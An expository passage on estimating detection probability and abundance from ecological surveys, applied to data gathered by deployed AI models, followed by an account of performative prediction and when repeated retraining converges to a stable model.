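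Ecologists estimate density by dividing the number of animals seen by the area searched and by the detection probability. Marques, Thomas and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating animal population density using passive acoustics*, extend this formula to sound recordings by removing the share of detections that are false and converting the number of calls into a number of animals. They advise measuring all these corrections at the same time and in the same region as the count. The same advice would apply to a company correcting this year's records with its reviewers' results on an old test set.

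Effort records provide a different kind of correction. For count data, analysts often put the logarithm of effort into the model as an offset, meaning a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1:

log(expected finds) = log(effort) + b₀ + b₁x,

where x is a feature of the site and the data determine b₀ and b₁. This makes expected finds proportional to effort, so it is equivalent to modelling finds per hour or per visit, as in the two-district policing example.

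The number of finds stops being proportional to effort when searchers begin to run out of things to find. If an hour's search finds half of what is there, and a second hour finds half of the rest, doubling the effort raises the finds from 50% to 75%, not to 100%. Instead of assuming proportionality, analysts can include effort as a covariate (an explanatory variable) and estimate its effect on counts or on p from the data.

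Effort records alone give only relative rates. If searchers find a fifth of all incidents per hour in every district, finds per hour correctly show how the districts compare, but not how many incidents there are in total. Relative rates were enough for Watson, Joy and colleagues (2019) in *Estimating Animal Utilization Distributions from Multiple Data Types*, because they wanted to know which waters endangered killer whales off British Columbia and Washington State use most in each month from May to October.

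Some of Watson and colleagues' sightings came from a boat with a GPS tracker, which showed exactly where the crew had searched. Others came from whale-watching companies, whose search effort they estimated from a programme that had monitored the boats. They warn that estimates can be too high when observers concentrate on areas where animals are densest. Using a model to send searchers to high-scoring places deliberately creates this pattern.

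### The assumptions and their counterparts in AI data

Occupancy estimates depend on four main assumptions: the true state does not change between visits, the visits are independent, there are no false detections, and the occupancy model accounts for differences in detection. The same assumptions apply, with some changes in detail, when an AI system gathers the data. Suppose an insurer uses a model to choose which claims to check for fraud. Each claim corresponds to a site, a fraudulent claim to an occupied site, and one reviewer's check to a visit.

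The method assumes that a site does not gain or lose the species between visits. MacKenzie and colleagues used only visits made between the first and last dates on which anyone heard a toad, so that silence outside the calling season would not count as a miss. If animals come and go at random, the method estimates the share of sites that the species uses at some point. For a wide-ranging carnivore, that share could be close to 100% even if very few animals exist. An insurance claim meets the assumption if both reviewers read the same unchanged file. A building might not, because the landlord could repair the wiring between inspections, and the second inspector would then correctly find no fault.

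Ecologists using this method assume that finding the species on one visit does not make it easier to find on the next. Karavarsamis and Huggins analysed four visits to each of 27 sites for the growling grass frog. Their estimate of p was 0.78 using all the visits, but 0.89 using only those after the first detection. Detection may have improved once someone had found the frog. The difference hardly affected the estimate of ψ, because four visits at either rate would detect the frog at almost every occupied site, but it could matter with only two visits.

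The insurer's equivalent is two blind reviews of the same claim, in which the second reviewer sees neither the first reviewer's verdict nor the model's score. Two runs of the same AI model would be a poor substitute because they would tend to miss the same frauds. Two different models trained on similar data could also share many weaknesses.

The analysis assumes that every recorded detection is correct. Miller et al. (2011) explain in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that ignoring false detections leads to overestimates of occupancy. Kelleher and colleagues add that a genuine sighting can still be false for a study's purposes, for example if a bird is only passing through and the researchers want to know where it breeds. An insurance reviewer might make a similar mistake by recording an arithmetic slip as fraud. The insurer could come closer to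 meeting the assumption by counting only the frauds that investigators later prove, but this would lower the detection probability.

The model must also account for differences in how easily observers detect the species. MacKenzie and colleagues allowed detection to vary with air temperature, which volunteers recorded at every visit. A pond with fifty toads is also easier to hear than one with two, and *Estimating abundance from repeated presence-absence data or point counts* builds this effect into the model. In the insurer's data, detection could vary with the reviewer, the time spent and the type of claim. The insurer would need to log these details for every review, including those that found nothing. MacKenzie and Royle also recommend rotating observers among sites, so that a site's results do not depend on one person's skill. The insurer could do this by assigning reviewers at random.

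Even if all four assumptions hold, the estimate describes only places like those surveyed. The toad volunteers chose their own wetlands, so the 49% may not apply to the whole region. MacKenzie and Royle describe a related mistake in studies that return only to sites where a species once lived. The species can disappear from those sites and spread to others that nobody checks, so the survey shows a decline even if the total is stable. Likewise, an insurer that double-checks only high-scoring claims learns the fraud rate only for those claims.

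The insurer would not have to review every claim twice. In *Integrated community occupancy models*, Doser, Leuenberger and colleagues (2021) combined a survey that had repeat visits with larger surveys that did not. The repeat visits supply the information about detection that the single visits lack. MacKenzie and Royle find little advantage in repeating visits at only some of the sites when ecologists plan a survey from scratch. But the insurer already has one review of many claims, so its only new expense would be second reviews of a random sample.

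## When can detection probability not be separated from abundance?

Occupancy models can separate presence from detection because observers visit the same place more than once, but many datasets have no repeat visits. For instance, people who upload wildlife photos rarely go back to check places where they saw nothing. Some statisticians argue that analysts can still estimate both from single visits, while others have found cases where even repeat visits are not enough.

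### One visit per place

A single visit to each site gives only the product ψp, where ψ is the chance that the species is present and p is the chance that the observer detects it if it is present. Features of the sites might seem to help separate the two, because a bird's presence may depend on tree cover and its detection on the distance to a road.

For records without a fixed list of sites, ecologists often use a thinned Poisson process. Animals have density λ(s) at location s, and each one enters the record with probability p(s), so the records have density λ(s)p(s). Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*, examine what happens if both parts depend on features through a logarithm (a log link):

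log λ(s) = β₀ + βx(s)

log p(s) = α₀ + αw(s)

Adding the two lines gives the logarithm of the density of records:

log λ(s)p(s) = (β₀ + α₀) + βx(s) + αw(s).

If x and w are separate features, such as tree cover and distance to a road, the data determine their effects, β and α. But the intercepts β₀ and α₀, which set the overall levels of abundance and detection, appear only as a sum. Raising β₀ by 0.69 and lowering α₀ by the same amount doubles the population, halves the detection probability and leaves the expected number of records unchanged everywhere. If tree cover affects both birds and observers, the data likewise determine only the sum of its two effects.

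Sightings alone can show how a species is distributed across a region, but not how many animals there are. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) cites a proof that one standard model's estimate of total abundance always equals the number of records in the dataset.

### Information from the shape of the curve

*Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (Sólymos and Lele, 2015) defends a way to recover both quantities from a single visit to each site. Suppose wind affects only detection and tree cover affects only presence. If two groups of sites have the same tree cover but different wind, dividing one group's recorded rate by the other's cancels the probability of presence and leaves the ratio of their detection probabilities.

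To turn ratios into probabilities, the analyst assumes that detection follows a particular curve, usually the logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₀ + αw)).

This curve rises almost exponentially while p is low and flattens as p approaches 1, so how much it flattens indicates how high p is. Sólymos and Lele require that no curve in the assumed family be a constant multiple of another, that at least one feature be continuous, and that presence and detection not depend on exactly the same features.

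An example shows how much information the flattening provides. Three zones contain equal numbers of animals, and observers search each zone harder than the last. In every row of this table, detection follows a logistic curve:

| Animals per zone | Detection in the three zones | Expected records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20%, 33%, 50% | 200, 333, 500 |
| 2,000 | 10%, 16%, 25% | 200, 323, 500 |
| 10,000 | 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5% | 200, 392, 755 |
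| 20,000 | 1.0%, 2.0%, 3.8% | 200, 390, 755 |

The first two rows differ by about 10 records in the middle zone, where chance alone would move the count by about 18. The gap would be as large as the chance variation with roughly three times as much data. The last two rows differ by only two records, and that gap would need over a hundred times as much data to match the chance variation.

Mottier and colleagues reach the same conclusion algebraically. They prove that the logistic curve makes the levels of both abundance and detection identifiable in a simple case, with constant density and one detection feature that takes at least four values. When detection is low everywhere, the logistic curve is almost exponential, and the two intercepts again appear only as a sum. An analyst who has only sightings does not know beforehand whether detection is low.

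In their simulations, the typical detection probability was about 3%, and each year produced a few hundred records. The effects of features were much easier to estimate than the overall levels of abundance and detection. The errors in these two levels had opposite signs, as expected if the data mainly determine their sum. Adding years of data helped, mostly in the first five to ten years, but much of the benefit came from assuming that each year's detection level was drawn from a common distribution. Without that assumption, some estimates were off by more than 100%, and the 95% intervals for the levels contained the true value less than half the time.

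The logistic assumption can also be wrong. Suppose half of the animals stay in burrows where no observer can see them. Detection then levels off at 50%, following a logistic curve scaled by one half. The single-visit method assumes that detection levels off at 100%, so it would estimate half the true population.

Sólymos and Lele accept this mathematics but consider such cases rare. They point out that every statistical method depends on assumptions, and that repeat-visit methods assume an unchanging population, which is often false. In their simulations, a repeat-visit model for changing populations was also biased when detection followed a scaled curve. They concede that single visits are especially weak for presence-or-absence data, where estimation is "extremely difficult". As evidence that scaled curves are rare, they note that analysts seldom use them, but this doesn't show how detection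 behaves.

Stoudt (2020), in *A Statistical Investigation of Species Distribution Models and Communication of Statistics*, proposes a way to check whether an estimate depends on the data or on the chosen curve. In a chapter written with Perry de Valpine and William Fithian, she simulates data whose true values are known, replaces the logistic curve with a very flexible one and increases the sample size. If the estimates converge on the true values, the quantity is nonparametrically identifiable, meaning the data determine it without assuming a particular curve.

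In one simulation, true occupancy rose in a straight line to about 75% and detection to about 50%. With two visits per site, the flexible estimates converged on both lines. With one visit to each of twice as many sites, the estimates matched the shape of the lines but not their height, even in the largest samples. Some occupancy estimates and some detection estimates reached 100%, but not for the same simulated data.

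The single-visit estimates still closely matched the product of occupancy and detection. Standard checks compare a model's predictions with the records, so they would not reveal the error. The average product does, however, set a lower bound on both average occupancy and average detection. An average of 0.75 means each must be between 0.75 and 1, but an average of 0.30 only places them between 0.30 and 1, which is seldom useful.

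A few repeat visits can make a model's estimates much less dependent on its assumptions. Luza, Alard and Barraquand (2025), in *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets*, describe earlier simulations of a model that assumes nearby sites and successive years are similar. The model's estimates depended on strict assumptions about the curves when every site was visited only once, but revisiting 10% of the sites removed that dependence.

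### When some animals are harder to detect

Repeat visits work if detection is the same at every occupied site or if recorded features explain the differences. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that when animals differ in how easily they are caught, for reasons nobody recorded, reasonable models can predict almost identical captures from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample then does not reveal which size is right.

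Link later gave an example that is easy to check. Scaled to whole numbers, biologists set traps on four occasions and catch 650 different animals. They catch 280 of them once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 all four times. Two populations would produce exactly these numbers on average:

- 853 animals, of which three-quarters have a 25% chance of capture on each occasion and one-quarter have a 75% chance. The traps miss 203 of them altogether.
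- 1,280 animals whose chances of capture vary continuously, with many close to zero (a beta distribution with parameters ½ and 1½). The traps miss 630.

The match is exact because the expected number of animals caught once, twice, three or four times depends only on the population size multiplied by the averages of p, p², p³ and p⁴. In the second population, all four averages are two-thirds as large but there are one and a half times as many animals, so the products are the same.

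This example appeared in a reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006), which had proved that population size is identifiable once the analyst chooses a family of distributions. Three occasions are enough for beta distributions, and a population made up of m groups needs at least 2m occasions. Link agreed, but answered that the data give no basis for choosing between families. Each of the two models above yields a single population size on its own, and both fit the data perfectly.

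Detection probability can be inseparable from abundance even when no animal is almost impossible to catch. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004), Link constructed a case in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six occasions. Two models predict the same captures, but for every 100 animals caught, one implies 22 uncaught and the other 15. Another pair of models predicts identical captures for any number of occasions up to nine.

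Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, object that Link's argument uses a likelihood that treats the number of animals caught as given, and argue that the complete likelihood can overcome the problem. In the trapping example, though, the expected number caught is 650 for both populations. The populations differ only in how much that number would vary across repeated surveys (a standard deviation of about 12 for one and 18 for the other), and a single survey gives only one count.

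The same problem affects the insurer that has several reviewers check each claim for fraud. If four independent reviews of every claim gave the capture numbers above, there could be either 853 or 1,280 fraudulent claims. Knowing the total number of claims doesn't help the insurer, because a fraud that all four reviewers miss looks the same as an honest claim.

### Repeated counts of unmarked animals

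N-mixture models use even less information than trapping studies, because someone who counts 20 birds on Monday and 20 on Tuesday does not know how many of the birds were the same.

In *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018) conclude that ordinary count data support reliable estimates only of relative abundance, unless the analyst makes questionable or untestable assumptions. They recommend using Poisson regression to estimate relative abundance, and collecting additional data that help estimate detection probability when absolute abundance is needed.

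Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, tested three likely violations of the models' assumptions: double counting, changes in population size between visits and changes in detection between visits. Small violations caused large errors, and goodness-of-fit tests were unlikely to reveal them.

Royle's Poisson model overestimates abundance when detection varies independently between visits, because it uses the correlation between repeat counts as its estimate of detection probability, p. Suppose sites have 40 animals on average and observers count 20, so average detection is 50%. If detection were constant, the correlation would be 0.5. If it varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the correlation falls to about 0.42, and dividing 20 by that figure gives 48 animals. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation falls to 0.28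 and the estimate rises to 72. An AI system's detection rate could vary by that much between software versions or between teams of reviewers.

### Is the correction worth making?

Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argue that ignoring missed detections "can actually be better than trying to adjust" for them. They fitted occupancy models to records of two Australian birds in patches of woodland surrounded by pine plantations, with two visits to each patch per survey. Surveyors seldom detected one of the birds, the yellow-rumped thornbill, twice at the same patch. Its estimated occupancy swung between 0 and 1, rising with plantation age in some surveys and falling in others.

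Welsh and colleagues' main argument concerns abundance, which affects detection but is unknown to surveyors. In the case they analysed, the occupancy model's bias was about as large as the bias from ignoring missed detections, and no one could tell from the data which estimate was closer to the truth.

Welsh and colleagues reported that 120 of 5,000 simulated datasets gave an occupancy estimate of zero at every site, although the data included detections. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014) replied in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* that a maximum-likelihood estimate cannot be zero at every site for such data, and they suspected the software. When they reran the simulations with a different package, they found the best-fitting values on the first attempt in 98.5% of cases.

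They also showed how misleading the uncorrected figure can be. In one scenario, 40% of sites are occupied and each visit has a 42% to 64% chance of detecting the species, rising with the age of the plantation. In another, 80% are occupied and the chance is 14% to 27%. After two visits, surveyors would have recorded the species at 27% to 35% of sites in the first scenario and at 21% to 37% in the second. An analyst who ignored missed detections would find similar occupancy in both, although it is twice as high in the second, and would wrongly conclude that it rises with plantation age.

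Guillera-Arroita and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally badly only when detection varies to an extreme degree between sites. A version of the earlier example with 100 sites illustrates both positions. The species is present at 60 sites, and surveyors visit every site twice. Average detection is always 50%, but now half of the occupied sites have a higher chance of detection than the other half. The analyst doesn't know this and assumes a single value of p:

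| Detection at the two halves | Sites with a sighting | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 60% and 40% | 44% | 58% |
| 70% and 30% | 43% | 52% |
| 90% and 10% | 35% | 37% |

In the last row, the correction removes almost none of the error because most of the second sightings come from sites where the species is easy to find, which makes surveyors look much better at finding it than they are. When sites differ moderately in how easy the species is to find, the correction removes most of the error.

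Detection probability can vary widely in practice. A 2014 review, *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology*, covered studies that estimated the probability of detection per survey. The median of their lowest estimates was 0.29, and the median of their highest was 0.71. Analysts can model some of that range using recorded conditions such as temperature, so the unexplained part is probably smaller.

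The corrected estimate also varies more from sample to sample than the uncorrected one, and Guillera-Arroita and colleagues acknowledge that its average error can be larger in small surveys. Lele (2015), in *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management*, shows how little information a small survey may contain by reanalysing only the first three visits to 27 wetlands in the American toad survey. A Bayesian analysis needs starting assumptions about which values are plausible, and he tried two that ecologists commonly regard as neutral. One treated all probabilities as equally likely, and the other was nearly flat on the log-odds scale, which favours probabilities near 0 and 1. Observers had heard toads at 37% of the wetlands, but the corrected estimate was 56% with one assumption and 80% with the other.

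Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) replied in *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse* that they had built their example to make a strong point, and that imperfect detection is only one of several sources of error. They showed that a correction can fail, but not that the uncorrected figure is reliable. In the table above, the uncorrected figure is too low in every row and never closer to the truth than the corrected one. It does have lower sampling error, which matters most in small surveys. Many AI systems collect thousands of records, so sampling error is less of a concern for them than unexplained differences in detection.

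### When a deployed model plans the visits

So far, the choice of sites has not depended on what was there. A deployed model changes this by sending searchers where it predicts they will find something, which statisticians call preferential sampling.

Single-visit methods need some features that affect detection but not presence, or the reverse. Directing effort according to a model's risk score undermines these methods, because the same score then predicts both. Suppose each step up in the score raises the true rate of violations by 20% and the chance of detecting one by 50%. Recorded violations then rise by 80% per step (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8), and the records alone do not show how much of that rise reflects more violations.

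With repeat visits, preferential sampling can be harmless. What matters is whether the choice of visits depended only on recorded data. If it did, the likelihood of the whole dataset splits into two factors:

P(visits and results) = P(visits chosen | record so far) × P(results | visits made, ψ, p).

The first factor does not contain ψ or p, so the analyst can ignore it when finding the values of ψ and p that fit best.

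In the earlier example, with 60 occupied sites out of 100 and a 50% chance of detection, surveyors visit every site once and find the species at 30. They then return only to those 30 sites, which a model selected, and find it at 15. Although the second round skips 70 sites, the likelihood still gives the right estimates, with p = 15/30 = 0.5 and ψ = 0.30/0.5 = 0.6, provided the analyst treats the skipped visits as missing. If the analyst instead records them as visits that found nothing, the standard two-visit model estimates occupancy at 34%.

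The correct result also requires that earlier detections do not affect later ones. *Effects of Prior Detections on Estimates of Detection Probability, Abundance, and Occupancy* (Riddle, Mordecai and colleagues, 2010) tested this in three bird datasets that differed in species, location and counting method. Models that allowed for such effects received 83% to 100% of the AIC weight, a measure of relative support based on how well each model fits, with a penalty for complexity. Their estimates differed substantially from those of models without the effects.

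If surveyors in the example detect the species on 80% of visits to sites where they have already found it, the second round gives 24 finds from 30 visits. The analyst would conclude that p = 0.8 and ψ = 0.375. Nothing in the data would contradict this, because every second visit followed a find. Visits to the 70 blank sites, where the first round found nothing, would reveal the error, because surveyors would find the species at about 15 of them and the mistaken estimates predict about 6. A random sample of the blank sites would show the same difference, though less precisely. A system that follows up only its successes never collects this evidence.

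Search effort guided by unrecorded knowledge is harder to correct for. Suppose tenants phone a housing supervisor about dangerous wiring, and nobody logs the calls. Of 100 buildings, 60 have faults. The supervisor sends inspectors to 50 of those 60 and to 10 of the 40 sound ones. Even if the inspectors miss nothing, they find faults in 83% of the buildings they visit, compared with the true rate of 60%. Repeat visits would correct for missed faults in the inspected buildings, but not for how the supervisor chose those buildings. Rangers who patrol based on unlogged tips create the same problem.

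The factor for the choice of visits now depends on the true state of the buildings, so the analyst cannot ignore it. The analyst would have to model how the supervisor chose, with no results from the uninspected buildings to check that model. If the supervisor had logged the calls, the analyst could estimate the fault rate separately for buildings with and without a call, as long as inspectors visited some of each. A deployed model's choices are easier to handle than a supervisor's because they depend on the model's inputs, but this helps only if the organisation kept those inputs and the analyst takes them into account.

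Even when all observer effort is recorded, analysts have no direct information about places that nobody visits. Luza and colleagues studied butterfly records from south-west France, a region divided into 90,290 squares of one square kilometre. About 80% of the squares had no butterfly records in 24 years. In 2018, the year with the most records, observers visited only 3.4% of the squares, mostly just once.

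Luza and colleagues then simulated surveys with such patterns. Their occupancy model performed well with uneven numbers of visits, and even with a feature that affected both presence and detection. But when they clustered the visits in space and time and left large gaps, the estimates for individual sites moved towards the overall average, which was itself too high. The errors also affected areas with plenty of data.

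## What does repeated retraining converge to when predictions change outcomes?

A performative effect occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a video platform expects people to watch a video for a long time, it displays the video more prominently, and people then watch it for longer. Repeated surveys can correct for missed animals, but not for this kind of effect. However, each retraining changes the predictions, and how outcomes respond can reveal the size of the effect.

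### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of this feedback in an earlier paper, also titled *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map gives D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. Features can change even if outcomes do not. For example, loan applicants might close credit lines to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The map depends only on θ, so deploying the same model next year must produce the same distribution as deploying it today.

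Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty for error, of model θ on a record z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. Checking whether a model is stable means comparing all models on that one dataset. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. Finding one requires comparing all models, each on the data it would produce if deployed.

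Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. Suppose a coin has a 70% chance of heads if the model gives a neutral forecast of 50%, and each percentage point above 50 raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the true chance 75%. Under squared loss, the optimal forecast is about 83%, even though it raises the true chance to only 77%. Both forecasts are above the 70% chance under a neutral forecast. The 83% forecast has a slightly lower average loss than the stable one (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

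A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it and refitting. The same data can't establish whether the model is optimal, because they don't show how people would respond to other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if three constants have the right sizes:

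- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- L, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes.
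- γ, the strong convexity, is the least rate at which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

If εL/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εL/γ. (Perdomo and colleagues write β for L, but Hardt and the next part use β for the strength of feedback.)

The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most Lεd. The slope on the second model's data is zero at the best fit to those data, so the slope on the first model's data is at most Lεd there. The slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from a minimum, so the two best fits are at most Lεd/γ apart, which is less than d. This makes retraining a contraction, and repeating a contraction always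 leads to a single fixed point.

Retraining converges faster the further the factor is below 1. Getting from a distance of 2 to within 0.01 takes 8 rounds if the factor is 0.5 and 104 rounds if it is 0.95. At 0.95, a company that retrained monthly would need over eight years.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable model, which can be adapted to a school. Suppose the school tutors a group of students whenever a model forecasts that their chance of graduating is below 50%, and that all of them graduate with tutoring but none do without it. If the model forecasts 0%, the school tutors them and they all graduate, so the retrained model forecasts 100%. The school then stops tutoring, nobody graduates, and the next model forecasts 0% again.

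Real responses can have jumps of this kind. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates in Wisconsin public schools jump at the predicted-score cutoff below which students get help. The theorem does not cover such jumps, because a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. They prove that a stable mixture exists for any distribution map. In the school example, the model could forecast slightly under 50% half the time and slightly over 50% the other half. Half of the students would graduate, and no single forecast would fit the combined data noticeably better. But this 50% graduation rate results from the mixture, since every student would graduate with tutoring and none would without it.

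Finding such a mixture requires deploying several models and observing how people respond. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) greatly reduced the number of deployments needed for a very precise result. That number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and they note that a large platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year.

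### The stable-signal model

The convergence theorem shows when retraining reaches a stable model, but not how that model relates to the world without it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, answers this question by adding an assumption about how predictions affect outcomes. For cases with features x, deploying the predictions f gives the average outcome

E[Y | x] = s(x) + βf(x).

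The stable signal s(x) does not depend on the model, and β measures the feedback from predictions to outcomes. On the video platform, s might reflect a video's quality, while βf is the extra watch time from prominent display. If β is negative, a higher prediction tends to lower the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts heavy traffic.

The platform retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, δf², where it chooses δ. For one kind of video, let m = s + βf be the average watch time under the current prediction f. A new prediction a then has an average loss of

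(a − m)² + δa² + a constant.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ), so the update rule is

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

The prediction stops changing when it reaches the fixed point s/(1 + δ − β). Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so it converges from any starting point if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Without a penalty (δ = 0), the fixed point is s/(1 − β).

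Suppose that the signal is 1 minute, β is 0.5, there is no penalty and the first prediction is 0:

| Deployed prediction | Average watch time it produces | Change at the next retraining | Change divided by the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 0 | |

Retraining converges to a prediction of 2 minutes, twice the stable signal. Every test on new data confirms this prediction, because people watch for 2 minutes on average when the platform predicts 2. With β = −0.5, retraining would instead settle at about 0.67 minutes, below the signal.

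### Recovering the signal from two retrainings

The last column of the table gives β. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the signal, so each change in the prediction is β times the previous change. Two retrainings are enough to find β, because the predictions 0, 1 and 1.5 change by 1 and then by 0.5, which gives β = 0.5/1 = 0.5. Subtracting the feedback from the last prediction then leaves the signal, 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If there is a penalty, β is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ.

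This calculation works only while the predictions are changing. Once the prediction settles at 2, the platform knows only that 2 = s + 2β. A signal of 1 with β = 0.5 fits this equation, as do a signal of 2 with no feedback and a signal of 0.2 with β = 0.9. More viewing data under the same model would not distinguish between them, just as more years of records could not separate the number of incidents from the chance of detecting them.

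The signal is also the average outcome when the prediction is zero, which may differ from the average outcome without a model. Before it had a model, the platform might have displayed every video as prominently as it now displays one with a predicted watch time of 1 minute. People would then have watched for an average of 1.5 minutes, not the 1 minute they watch when the prediction is zero. To work out the average outcome without a model, the analyst must know which prediction has the same effect as having no model.

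The penalty matters when feedback is strong. With a signal of 1, β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. With δ = 1, they are 0, 0.5, 0.875 and approach 2. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from overfitting its training data, but in Hardt's model the penalty limits feedback. It also makes the predictions too low, since a prediction of 2 minutes leads to 4 minutes of viewing. β can still be calculated from the changes between predictions, which are 0.5 and then 0.375. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.75, and multiplying by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5.

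Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that adding a penalty to force convergence can remove the stable models that matter. They also prove that once εL/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. This holds even with squared loss and a linear response. It is consistent with Hardt's results because the hard cases restrict the parameters to a bounded set. Without that restriction, a linear response leaves only a system of linear equations to solve.

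If β is the same for every video, retraining multiplies all the signals by the same positive factor, so Hardt concludes that it preserves their ranking but not their absolute values. In his example, clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item, and retraining still converges to quality. Convergence would be slow, however. If each round multiplies the error by 0.9, removing nine-tenths of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

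The ranking can change if feedback varies between videos. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and β = 0.8, while video B has a signal of 3 and β = 0.25. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 5 minutes for A and 4 for B, so A ranks first despite its weaker signal. Hardt shows that an analyst can still recover each video's β and signal from its own sequence of predictions.

### Linear effects, drift and missing cases

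The two-step method can give a wrong answer without warning if the effect is not linear. Suppose the platform promotes every video with a predicted watch time above 1.2 minutes, and that people watch a certain video for 1.5 minutes with promotion and 1 minute without. If the first prediction is 2, the next two are both 1.5. The second change is zero, so the analyst concludes that β = 0 and that the signal is 1.5. If the first prediction had been 0, retraining would have settled at 1 instead, and both values are stable and match the data collected under them.

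Smooth curves cause less trouble. Hardt shows that the same update rule holds for yes-or-no outcomes if the log-odds of a yes, not its probability, are linear in the deployed score and the developer trains with the standard logistic loss. The developer can also do a partial check by retraining a third time, since the ratio of successive changes should stay the same.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies models that give yes-or-no answers, where each answer has its own linear effect on the probability of the outcome. In one example, a pessimistic diagnosis makes a disease more likely to progress. If the diagnosis moves the probability a tenth of the way towards certainty, 40% becomes 46%. An analyst who knows the size of the effect can reverse it: (0.46 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.4. Kirev and colleagues show that anyone who knows the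 effect and has data from before deployment can estimate how often any model would be wrong after deployment. They also prove that learning is impossible if the effect can take any form.

The two-step method also assumes that nothing else changes between retrainings. Hardt shows that if the signal or the feedback drifts, the ratio no longer isolates β. In the watch-time example, suppose the signal rises from 1 to 1.1 just before the second retraining. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 1.6, which gives an estimate of 0.6 for β. If the signal instead rises just before the fourth retraining, the last three predictions are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.975, which gives estimates of 0.9 for β and 0.4 for the signal. The error is larger in the second case because the changes from retraining have become smaller relative to the drift.

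Drift does less harm to retraining itself. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that come partly from the response to the model and partly from an outside source that changes over time. The stable model moves as that source changes, and retraining follows it. The total extra loss depends on how far the first model was from the stable one and on the total distance the stable one moves. The outside data also help retraining converge. If they make up 40% of the data, the factor that governs convergence falls by 40%. A platform's model could therefore track slow changes well even if the platform's estimate of the signal is badly wrong.

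Hardt's method allows the model to change how often each kind of case appears. If the platform shows cooking videos to ten times as many people, the average watch time for a cooking video with given features still follows the same formula. But the method still needs overlap, because if the platform stops showing videos with low predictions, its new predictions for those videos are extrapolations. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies performative prediction with missing labels.

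The model must also be flexible enough to fit each kind of case. If it fits a single straight line to a curved relationship, showing more of one kind of video changes the line's slope, even if watch times for every kind stay the same. The analyst could mistake that change for feedback.

### Noise in the estimates

The calculations so far assume unlimited data in every round. With a finite sample, each retrained model contains some random error, and its predictions then influence the next dataset. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, divide the error after each round into new sampling error and the effect of the error inherited from the previous model. In the watch-time example, this gives

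new variance = β² × old variance + sampling variance of one round.

After many rounds, the variance is 1/(1 − β²) times that of a single round, or 1.33 times for β = 0.5 and 5.3 times for β = 0.9.

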